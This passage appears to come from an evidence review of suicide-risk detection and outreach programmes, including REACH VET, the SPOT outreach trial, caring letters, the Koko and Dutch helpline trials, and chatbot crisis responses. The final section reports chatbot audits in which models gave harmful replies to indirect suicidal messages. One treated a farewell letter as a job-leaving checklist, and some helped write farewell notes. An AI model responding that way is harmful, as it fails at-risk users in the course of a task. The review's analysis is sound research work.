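3. The clinician reviews the patient's care and considers adding to it, for example with a safety plan, more frequent contact or help with coping.
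4. The clinician contacts the veteran to discuss any changes.
5. The coordinator and the clinician record what they did.

Staff took several years to do all this reliably, according to figures from McCarthy:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to reach the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
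| Staff succeeded (share of those tried) | 74% | 71% | 89% |

By September 2021, staff were reaching about 88% of flagged patients, up from 61% at the end of 2018. These are intermediate outcomes, and a clinician can record a review without changing the patient's care.

### Whether REACH VET reduced suicide attempts

The VA launched the programme nationally, so there were no untreated facilities for comparison. A before-and-after comparison would also be misleading, because the model flags patients partly for recent suicide attempts and hospital stays, and many of them would improve without the programme.

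McCarthy and colleagues addressed both problems with a triple-difference design covering 173,313 people. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. In both periods, they also followed patients in the next risk tier, which the programme did not cover. These patients were in the top 0.3% for risk at their facility but not the top 0.1%. For each group, they compared the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt in the six months before the model identified them with the share in the six months after.

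| Change in share with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The estimated effect is the gap between the two differences:

−6 − (−4) = −2 percentage points

A before-and-after study would have credited REACH VET with the whole 10-point fall, although similar patients had improved by 7 points without it.

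After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers estimated an effect of 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Among the 40,816 patients flagged, that would mean about 2,000 fewer people with a documented attempt in the following six months. The unadjusted estimate would mean about 800 fewer.

The smaller figure is safer to use. Flagged patients in the two periods had almost the same average age (49.8 and 49.4), and 93% and 94% of them were men, so adjusting for age and sex should not have changed the result much. The estimated effect on new safety plans also more than doubled after adjustment, from 3.6 to 7.7 points. The cause may be the way the statistical model converts relative changes into percentage points. The 5-point estimate would also require a large effect among the patients staff reached, who made up 32% of flagged patients at the start of the period and 61% at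 the end. If only those patients benefited, the share of them with an attempt must have fallen by more than 8 points to produce that estimate.

Even the 2-point estimate depends on an assumption that did not fully hold. For most outcomes, the groups had not been moving in parallel beforehand, so the researchers added the third comparison. When they repeated the check on this triple-difference design, they still found statistically significant drift in every outcome except those based on appointments. They describe the drift as close to zero, and in a study this large even trivial drift would be statistically significant. But a 2-point effect is also small, so a little drift could account for a good part of it.

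Changes in how attempts are recorded could also bias the results in either direction. McCarthy and colleagues point out that clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may document more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. But previous attempts also help to determine who gets flagged. If VA staff recorded attempts more thoroughly in 2017 than in 2014, the model would have flagged more people just after an attempt, and the later group would have shown a larger fall in recorded attempts even without any help.

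### Other outcomes and deaths

The changes in care were modest. For every 100 flagged patients, the adjusted estimates were about 31 more completed outpatient appointments, eight fewer psychiatric admissions and three fewer days with an emergency visit. Outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly. Among flagged patients with no safety plan in the previous two years, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% before the programme.

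Neither evaluation of deaths found a benefit. Dent and colleagues used hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 would favour the programme. For suicide, the ratio was 1.18 after six months, 1.25 after 12 months and 0.92 after 24 months, and all three confidence intervals included 1. Taken at face value, the 12-month interval (0.94 to 1.67) is compatible with a reduction of at most 6%, and the 24-month interval (0.68 to 1.24) with a reduction of up to 32%. Dent and colleagues caution that they may not have fully accounted for differences between the groups.

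Deaths from all causes did not change either, with a ratio of 1.03 after 24 months. Suicides made up less than 7% of those deaths, so this result is weak evidence about suicide prevention.

Both evaluations tested the original model, not version 2.0. The evaluation of suicide attempts covers only the first two years, when staff reached far fewer patients than they did later. The programme could be working better now, but the VA would need a new evaluation to know.

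### Getting clinicians to act on a flag

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how to present a flag so that clinicians respond. The trial took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics don't screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological conditions raise it. When a patient checked in, a model estimated their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the records system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up alert or a passive icon in the patient summary.

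The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%.

| | Pop-up alert (289 visits) | Passive icon (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to screen | 42% | 4% |
| Notes documented a screening | 22% | 4% |

The alert worked better, producing about one extra documented screening for every five or six alerts. But the notes had no record of a screening for almost half of the decisions to screen. A hospital that counted clicks on the alert would therefore report nearly twice as many screenings as its notes recorded.

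Every flagged visit in the trial got one of the two prompts, so there was no comparison group without one. A year earlier, without prompts, clinicians in the same clinics had documented a screening at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The icon did no better than that, and possibly worse. Clinicians start to ignore interruptive alerts that appear too often, and limiting alerts to 8% of visits helps contain that problem.

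The trial can't show whether the alert reduced harm. Neither group had any recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues had not designed the trial to detect a difference in attempts.

The model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. The average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the following month, but none were recorded. Some attempts may have been missed, perhaps because another hospital treated the patient, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A hospital that planned its staffing around the predictions would have expected far too many emergencies.

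### The outreach trial that increased self-harm

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) did measure harm in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, reported in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*. They randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients in four American health systems before seeking their consent. All had reported on a questionnaire having thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days. Two of the three groups were offered extra help for up to a year, on top of their usual care.

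In the first programme, care management, a care manager working mostly through online messages regularly assessed the patient's suicide risk, encouraged follow-up care and sent recommendations to the patient's clinicians. The second was an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, opposite action and paced breathing. The therapy, a talking treatment, has reduced repeated self-harm in trials with volunteers. Coaches messaged patients to encourage practice and sent reminders to those who had stopped visiting the site.

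| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal or non-fatal self-harm within 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care | – | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 97.5% confidence interval | – | 0.84 to 1.37 | 1.02 to 1.64 |

Care management made no clear difference to self-harm, with an interval ranging from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase. Skills training was associated with about one extra person harming themselves for every 120 offered it. The lower end of the interval for skills training is only just above 1, which would mean no difference, so the increase could still be due to chance, but a worthwhile benefit is very unlikely. Of the 540 people who harmed themselves, 45 died, too few to compare deaths between the groups.

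### Why skills training may have done harm

Better recording of self-harm among patients in contact with the programme seems unlikely to explain the excess. The excess did not shrink when the researchers counted only events that led to death or a hospital stay. The hazard ratio was 1.34, although the interval was wider (0.94 to 1.91) because there were fewer events.

A more plausible one involves patients who started the course and gave up. Simon and Shortreed report how participation changed over the year:

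| Share of patients offered the programme | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|
| Actively declined | 22% | 13% |
| Never responded to three invitations | 44% | 45% |
| Took part at any point | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond three months | 26% | 12% |
| Took part beyond nine months | 17% | 2% |

About 26% of patients offered skills training started it but stopped within three months, compared with 5% of those offered care management. In both programmes, those who stopped early had the highest rate of self-harm and those who declined the offer had the lowest, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

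People who try a self-help course and find it useless might feel more hopeless, and reminders to return could make that worse. Simon told the Collaboratory that a team should not keep contacting a patient who finds the outreach unhelpful, and that programmes need real-time feedback to know when that is happening. The participation figures don't prove that disappointment with the course or the reminders caused the harm, because patients were not randomly assigned to drop out. The most distressed patients may have been the most likely both to try the course and to abandon it. Organisations can still easily ask people whether the messages help and stop sending them to those who say no.

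The programmes were also much less intensive than the treatments that inspired them. Full dialectical behaviour therapy includes individual and group sessions, but this course had no group sessions and taught only four skills. The research blog The Mental Elf says it isn't clear why the researchers chose those four. Simon and Shortreed ask whether they skipped a step by going straight from trials with a few hundred motivated volunteers to one with thousands of patients who had not asked for help. A medium-sized trial of the low-intensity version could have tested whether patients found it useful, although it would have been too small to detect the increase in self-harm.

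Better targeting would probably not have made skills training work, because its effect was much the same whatever risk of suicidal behaviour a model predicted for the patient at the start. Care management looked somewhat better among patients with a diagnosed personality disorder or a previous injury or poisoning, but these were two of many subgroup comparisons, so both findings could easily be due to chance.

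### What follows from the outreach trial

Simon, Shortreed and colleagues conclude that health systems should not adopt either programme as tested. But they also write that the results "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk", as quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022). In an accompanying editorial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggest that the problem may have been how the programmes were delivered, rather than the therapies behind them.

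That is a fair defence of the therapies, but a health system buys the delivery as well. If a treatment works in a clinic but not as a series of messages, it does not help anyone who can only afford the messages.

SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that every patient, including those in the comparison group, already had access to specialist mental health services. Low-intensity help might achieve more where people would otherwise get nothing, but the trial gives no evidence either way. One programme appears to have done harm, so low-intensity help is not necessarily harmless.

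### Caring letters to crisis-line callers

Caring letters are short, friendly messages that remind people at risk that someone cares about them and that help is available, without asking for anything in return. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied 102,709 veterans who had in effect flagged themselves by contacting the Veterans Crisis Line. Each veteran was due to receive nine cards over a year, each with a list of mental health resources enclosed.

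The study randomised only who signed the caring letters, though it is often described as a randomised trial of the letters themselves. Half of the veterans got cards from a clinician and half from a fellow veteran, in both cases someone they had never met. Within a year, 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the fellow-veteran group had attempted suicide, a difference that was not significant. In interviews, many recipients couldn't remember who had sent the cards.

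To test whether the letters themselves helped, the researchers compared recipients with veterans who had contacted the line but got no letters, mostly because they contacted it before the scheme began. The hazard ratio for suicide attempts was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). At face value, that rules out a reduction of more than 5%. However, the scheme began in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, which may have changed both who called and how they fared. The researchers had planned to address this with a difference-in-differences analysis but abandoned it because the trends were not parallel.

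After statistical adjustment, recipients were more likely than the comparison group to use mental health care, with hazard ratios of 1.19 for outpatient care and 1.14 for inpatient care. In the raw figures, however, a smaller share of recipients used outpatient care (71% versus 75%). Adjustment makes sense because recipients had also used less outpatient care before they called, but an intermediate outcome that changes direction after adjustment is weak support for a programme.

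Earlier research on caring letters was more favourable. A meta-analysis cited by Reger and colleagues found fewer suicide attempts after one year, though not after two. In earlier trials, the messages came from someone the patient knew, which may be why they work. The researchers planned a further study of suicide deaths, according to the University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*.

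### Same-day safety planning in primary care

The most encouraging result comes from 19 Kaiser Permanente Washington primary care sites that had also taken part in the outreach trial. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (Richards, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a programme that began at each site on a randomly assigned date. All adult patients were due a yearly depression questionnaire, and those who reported frequent suicidal thoughts answered more detailed questions. Staff connected anyone who had recently planned or intended a suicide attempt with a member of the care team, usually a social worker, to write a safety plan the same day.

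Suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit fell by 25%, from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.4 to 2.6 fewer per 10,000). This outcome is a measure of harm, but the study was too small to look at deaths separately.

The cause of the fall is less clear. Sites wrote only 5.5 more safety plans per 10,000 patients, yet recorded 1.5 fewer attempts. If the extra plans alone caused the fall, more than a quarter of the patients who received them would otherwise have attempted suicide within 90 days, which is hard to believe. The social workers may have written better plans than patients got before, and they also offered short-term counselling. Referrals to longer treatment don't explain the fall, since slightly fewer patients started psychotherapy.

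The sites introduced screening and care for alcohol and drug problems at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two programmes. The original trial was about alcohol care, and the analysis of suicide attempts was secondary. Because every site moved from usual care to the new programme, the estimate also depends on whether the researchers adjusted correctly for changes over time.

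### What separates the promising programmes from the failures

The programmes differ in how they reached patients, but also in how researchers tested them:

| Programme | Who acted on the flag | Comparison | Self-harm or suicide attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | The patient's clinician | Earlier patients and the next risk tier | 2 to 5 points lower |
| Primary care safety planning | Clinic staff, on the same day | Sites with random start dates | 25% lower |
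| Care management | A care manager, mostly by message | Randomly assigned patients | No clear difference |
| Online skills training | A website and a coach | Randomly assigned patients | 29% higher |
| Caring letters | A stranger, by post | Mostly earlier callers | No clear difference |

In the two promising programmes, staff at the patient's own clinic acted on the flag, which could change the patient's care. The other programmes relied on someone outside the patient's usual care. The two programmes tested in the outreach trial also needed patients to accept an invitation and keep taking part, and most did not.

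This is a reasonable basis for choosing what to try next, but it isn't an established finding. The outreach trial, the only one to randomly assign individual patients to a programme or to usual care, found no benefit. The favourable results come from designs more vulnerable to changes over time and to changes in how staff record attempts. Perhaps REACH VET would also have shown no effect if the VA had tested it the same way. The programmes also served different people, from the 0.1% of veterans at highest estimated risk to everyone who visited a primary care clinic.

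None of this evidence shows that a prediction model adds anything to a questionnaire. The primary care programme used a questionnaire alone. When Walsh and colleagues published their trial in January 2025, they knew of no earlier randomised trial of a model-driven programme.

One such trial is under way in the mental health clinics of three American health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) explains that in ordinary care the risk assessment process can end when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies having suicidal thoughts. In the trial, a flag from the model prompts the clinician to carry out a full risk assessment anyway, and the clinician decides what to do next. Clinics start using the model in a random order, and the researchers count suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days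 of a visit. If attempts don't fall, the researchers will need their data on referrals and treatment to tell whether the model flagged the wrong patients or the clinics had too little to offer them.

The VA could run an even more direct test without taking help away from anyone. Almost 49,000 veterans entered the next risk tier during the first 22 months of REACH VET and stayed in ordinary care. If the VA has the staff to expand the programme, it could randomly choose which veterans in that tier to include and compare suicide attempts between the two groups.

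## Getting flagged social media users to use crisis services

Unlike a clinic, a social media platform can't change a flagged user's treatment and may not know their name, so many platforms just show a helpline number. In a trial on the peer-support service Koko, a short automated exchange raised the share of flagged users who said they had used a crisis service. A Dutch trial that recorded clicks on a helpline link found no such increase.

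### A number on the screen

Platforms often automatically show a box with hotline details to anyone who searches for or posts about suicide. This is cheap, and platforms can easily count how many boxes they display. But the box can help only if the person notices it, is willing to talk to a stranger, gets through and finds the conversation useful. Platforms can't observe any of this, except perhaps a tap on the link.

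Many people who seek help in a crisis turn to someone other than a crisis line. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports that 17.5% of those who sought help contacted 988, the national crisis line. About 53% went to a health care provider and 40% to family or friends. Some users who don't respond to a helpline box may therefore get help elsewhere, but a platform that offers only a helpline leaves out the sources people use most.

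### The first Koko trial

On Koko, users anonymously describe a stressful situation and other users reply. The average age of users in a separate survey was 18. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app as they signed up in August and September 2017. The versions differed only in what happened after a user was flagged, so comparing the flagged users in each group was fair.

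1. A classifier checked each post for signs that someone was at risk of serious, imminent physical harm, from themselves or from an abuser. If its confidence was 95% or lower, three trained moderators judged the post, on average in under two minutes.
2. A chatbot asked flagged users what was troubling them and let them say that the flag was a mistake. It asked those with the most serious concerns about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts.
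3. Both groups saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and problem. The control group then went back to using the app.
4. The chatbot asked the intervention group how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who didn't answer "very likely" could pick from five common worries and read two or three sentences about each.

For example, users who feared that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

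The system flagged 1,580 of the 29,304 users who posted something. Of those flagged, 281 said the flag was wrong and 264 said they had been writing about somebody else, so about a third did not accept that they were in crisis. The researchers had expected fewer than 10% of flags to be wrong, based on a test sample in which true cases were much more common than in the trial. Given the share of users flagged in the trial, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity imply that about 65% of flags were correct, which is almost exactly the share of flagged users who accepted that they were in crisis. The close match is partly luck, because the test figures describe single posts and don't account for the moderators, but it suggests that many of the denials were honest.

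Among users who answered the follow-up, 41% of those who had called the flag a mistake and 48% of those who had written about somebody else said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users were hiding a crisis. Others may have been seeking help for a friend. Some may also have counted opening a link as using the service, which would make the trial's main outcome less meaningful.

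### What the exchange achieved

In the intervention group, 21.8% of users said they were very likely to use crisis services. Of those users, 69% later reported using them, compared with 43% of the rest. The most common reasons for reluctance were just wanting to chat (53%), not wanting anyone to call the police (43%) and having thoughts that felt too intense (31%).

In the follow-up survey, 48.9% of the intervention group and 39.8% of the control group said they had tried at least one of the services, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). Counting non-respondents as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one more person using a service for every 23 flagged.

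Only 41.3% of flagged users answered the survey. If the intervention lowered use of services by about seven percentage points among those who didn't answer, it would have no overall benefit. This seems unlikely because the two groups had similar response rates, but high-risk users were slightly less likely to answer.

The survey also relied on users' own reports, typically about 11 hours after they saw the list. The same chatbot that had encouraged one group to use the services asked whether they had, so some may have said yes to please it or to avoid embarrassment. For more than 40% of the users who reported using a service, the researchers couldn't tell which one.

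It isn't clear which part of the exchange worked, if any did. Users who explored more worries were no more likely to use a service, although the groups were small. The researchers didn't ask the control group how likely they were to seek help, and that question alone may have prompted some people to act. They recommend asking both groups in future trials.

Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, a for-profit company that sells safety services to social networks. That is a reason to want an independent replication. The trial measured only an intermediate outcome, not self-harm or suicide.

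In both groups, more than three times as many users reported contacting a text line as a suicide hotline, so a platform with young users should probably list a text or chat service first.

### A one-minute response

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a second, later trial with Koko, which compared a one-minute "enhanced" crisis response with the usual hotline details. According to an article quoted on downes.ca, Koko's algorithm detected crisis-related language on partner platforms such as Tumblr and sent those users to Koko. A chatbot asked them what they were struggling with. If their answers suggested they were at risk, it randomly assigned them to one of the two responses.

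Before joining a group, everyone in this trial had therefore given an answer that suggested they were at risk, whereas the first trial kept users who said the flag was wrong. The first trial still needed an independent replication, and this was not one because Morris was again one of the researchers. A Dutch trial came closer to being an independent replication.

### The Dutch helpline trial

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Koko approach for 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. The participants had chosen to take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's website, so they were flagged by their answers and not by their posts. About 3,800 people take the test each month. Some 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

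The trial randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone had to give a reason they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read general advice, while the intervention group read advice matched to their reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The most common reason was that people didn't think their problems were serious enough. The Koko researchers had left a similar belief out of their exchange because they couldn't tell whether a user who felt safe was mistaken.

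At the end, participants chose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline". Among those who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline. The upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of about four percentage points, so an effect as large as the nine-point one in the first Koko trial is unlikely.

The tailored advice did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, averaging 2.78 on a five-point scale against 2.55. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, and it may be, but it also shows that a message can change what people say about seeking help without changing what they do next, which is the main worry about the Koko results. The researchers couldn't check whether anyone called later because the helpline is anonymous.

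More than a third of participants left before the end (40% of the intervention group and 34% of the control group). If none of them used the link, then 20% of the intervention group and 24% of the control group used it, which still gives no sign of a benefit.

| Trial | How researchers measured use | Comparison group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Users' reports, about 11 hours later | 39.8% | 48.9% |
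| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Clicks on a helpline link | 35.7% | 33.1% |

The Dutch and first Koko results could both be right. The Dutch control group also had to think about why they were reluctant, whereas Koko's control group did not. If being asked about their reluctance prompts people to act, the Dutch study would have missed the effect because it asked both groups.

Having to choose a button may have mattered more than the advice. At least 22% of the people randomised used the link, more than twice the usual share of test-takers who reach the contact page, even though the trial had excluded those most willing to call. The comparison is rough because participants had volunteered for a study. A platform could easily test whether requiring a choice matters by randomly showing flagged users either a passive box or a screen where they must choose.

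Researchers can also count contacts with a crisis line directly. A VA trial recruited 301 veterans who were treated in hospital for a suicidal crisis and had not recently used the Veterans Crisis Line. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Crisis Line Facilitation* describes a session in which a therapist discusses the patient's reluctance to call, then stays in the room while the patient makes a practice call. The main outcome, according to MedPath's *Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients*, is how often patients contact the line.

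### Too few flagged users on RallyPoint

Harvard researchers planned three trials on RallyPoint, a social network for American military personnel and veterans. They trained a model to find posts in which users described their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (Zuromski, Low and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model had a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 64%.

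Suicidal posts made up about 9% of the test set, because the team had used keywords to choose which posts to label. If they made up 1% of posts in everyday use, about one flag in six would be correct. The share of correct flags could be higher, since ordinary posts about jobs or military history are easier to rule out than the posts in the test. A correct flag may also refer to a past suicide attempt, because the team counted posts about those as suicidal.

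Zuromski and colleagues accepted more wrong flags because users can scroll past a message they don't need, but they would want a higher positive predictive value before using the model to trigger a welfare check. They also found that 91% of the suicidal posts were comments on other people's posts, so a platform that scans only users' own status updates would miss those comments.

One trial tested a pop-up version of the Koko exchange. Both groups also got RallyPoint's usual response, a supportive message from a staff member, typically within 24 hours. FindATrial's *Using social media to help reduce suicide risk among servicemembers and veterans* lists a planned enrolment of 1,000, but the researchers enrolled 29 people in almost 16 months and stopped in March 2025. The registry entry for *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* gives slow recruitment as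 the reason. A copy of the entry on Syfrah (2023), last updated in August 2025, shows no results, and 29 people would be too few to show much.

Neither of the other two trials was completed. In one, half of the site's active users were to see a banner beside flagged posts, linking to advice on supporting a distressed peer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* lists this trial as terminated with 942 of about 80,000 planned participants. The trial was designed to measure replies to flagged posts and clicks on the banner, not whether the person in distress got help. The researchers withdrew the third trial, which aimed to reduce the stigma of talking about mental health, before anyone enrolled.

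The trial had too few participants for the model's accuracy to help. Before a trial, a platform should run its detector for a few weeks without intervening and count how many different users it flags. Smaller networks will probably have to pool their trials.

Some programmes use people instead of pop-ups to approach young people online. In Oregon, the non-profit Lines for Life has monitored social media since 2019 and intervened when young people seemed to be at risk. According to Medical Xpress' *Crisis intervention program leverages social media to reduce suicide risk* (2024), the programme may have helped deter more than 150 suicide attempts in five years. But we can't tell from records of interventions how many of those young people would have attempted suicide if nobody had intervened.

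### Whether contacting a helpline lowers later risk

Getting more people to contact a helpline is worthwhile only if the contact helps them. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) describes an American study in which counsellors asked callers about their mental state and suicidal feelings at the start and end of the call. Callers reported significant improvements, which is a good sign. However, the study had no control group, so regression to the mean could explain part of the change, and some callers may have told the counsellor what they thought the counsellor wanted to hear. The improvements also don't show whether callers were safer a week later.

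Calls may also lead to treatment. Public Health Post's *Answering the Call* reports that nearly 80% of people who called the Veterans Crisis Line used behavioural health services in the following month, up from 43% in the month before. Use rose most among callers in the most urgent need. Some callers would have sought care anyway, because the crisis itself could have led them to a clinic. The VA runs both the line and the clinics, which makes referrals easier. The general 988 service isn't part of a health system, so referring social media users to it would probably lead to a smaller increase in treatment.

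This evidence suggests short-term relief and better access to care, which are intermediate outcomes, but it does not establish that helplines prevent suicide attempts. The study of caring letters can't show this either, since everyone who received them had already contacted the crisis line.

Researchers can't ethically forbid people to call a helpline, but they can randomise how strongly a platform encourages them to call and then compare suicide attempts. The difficulty is size. Suppose 3% of flagged users would attempt suicide during the follow-up period, and contacting a helpline cuts that risk by a fifth. The first Koko exchange raised reported use by 4.4 percentage points across all flagged users, so it would reduce attempts by less than 1%:

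0.044 × 0.20 = 0.0088

That is about one attempt prevented for every 3,800 flagged users. Automated messages are cheap enough that this could still be worthwhile, but a trial would need about 6.5 million flagged users in each group to detect the effect. Even if an intervention raised crisis service use by 40 percentage points, a trial of it would need about 76,000 users per group. A very large platform might be able to run a trial of that size if it could link flagged users to health records.

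## Responding to a suicidal user in a chatbot conversation

A chatbot is already talking to the user it flags, so it can do more than show a helpline number. The newest general-purpose chatbots mostly respond well when someone says outright that they are suicidal, but they are less reliable when the signs are indirect. Most studies evaluate the chatbot's replies but don't measure what happens to users afterwards.

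### What ChatGPT and Claude do

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead. Automated systems also monitor conversations for signs of acute distress, and in September 2025 OpenAI began moving some flagged conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company believes these models apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

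A chatbot can also use warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk. For example, a user might say on Monday that they want to die, then on Tuesday ask a question that would look harmless on its own. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, the update raised the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spanning several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%.

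If the concern is serious, other people may become involved. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert, and adults can set up Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that in the most serious cases ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help, which leaves them to contact emergency services themselves.

Anthropic says a separate classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts. If it detects them, a banner offers helplines for the user's country and can also link to a tool from Koko, now a non-profit, for writing a safety plan in about five minutes. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that users can dismiss the banner, that it won't reappear for about two hours, and that the company does not pass conversations to the helplines or to Koko. The detection systems also cover fiction about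 suicide and users who want advice on helping someone else, so many banners will reach people who don't need them, which Anthropic prefers to missing someone who does.

Alerting other people takes more care, and so more staff. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly one million people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT every week would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because it covers only serious cases among users who have named a contact. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read, although it may not be the team that reviews these alerts.

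The alerts to parents may also be unreliable. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), a report found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had not alerted parents. In the same month, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk after extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group's earlier tests of Claude were more favourable in that Claude showed crisis services to test accounts representing teenagers and held firm when testers pushed back (Common Sense Media, 2026).

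### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) warns that these estimates could change significantly as the company's methods improve.

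Wrong flags could account for much of the 0.15%. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of the users who were not at risk, they would make up about two-thirds of a raw count of 0.15%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimate. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who hints at a plan without stating it.

### Audits with scripted messages and simulated users

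*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets. Each model answered every message three times, with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the five models tested, scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Messages about suicidal thoughts | Messages about self-harm |
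|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.8% | 6.4% | 17.5% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. The other two columns are more useful to an organisation choosing a model. In those, the worst model gave harmful replies about 15 times as often as the best. The scores are only approximate, since the judge came within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two humans.

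All five models had trouble with indirect messages. One user had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone, and GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job. Models also gave neutral, factual answers to requests for dangerous information, even though a model could label the same messages as signs of a crisis, so better detection alone would not have fixed those replies. The models often gave American helpline numbers, although the researchers ran the tests outside the United States.

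Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in their review of 29 papers, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*. Chatbots did worst when the user's risk was moderate or the wording was ambiguous, and they often took several turns to suggest a crisis service. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, by contrast, almost every first reply recommended outside help. Both results can be true if the audits differed in how plainly the user disclosed the risk.

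Newer models respond better to suicidal users, but not equally in every situation. In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It used anonymised data on real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than earlier ones. Most of the remaining problems arose when users presented their situation as a practical task. Some models helped write a story, or occasionally a farewell note, even when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Transluce's chief scientist told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are poor at noticing distress in such requests.

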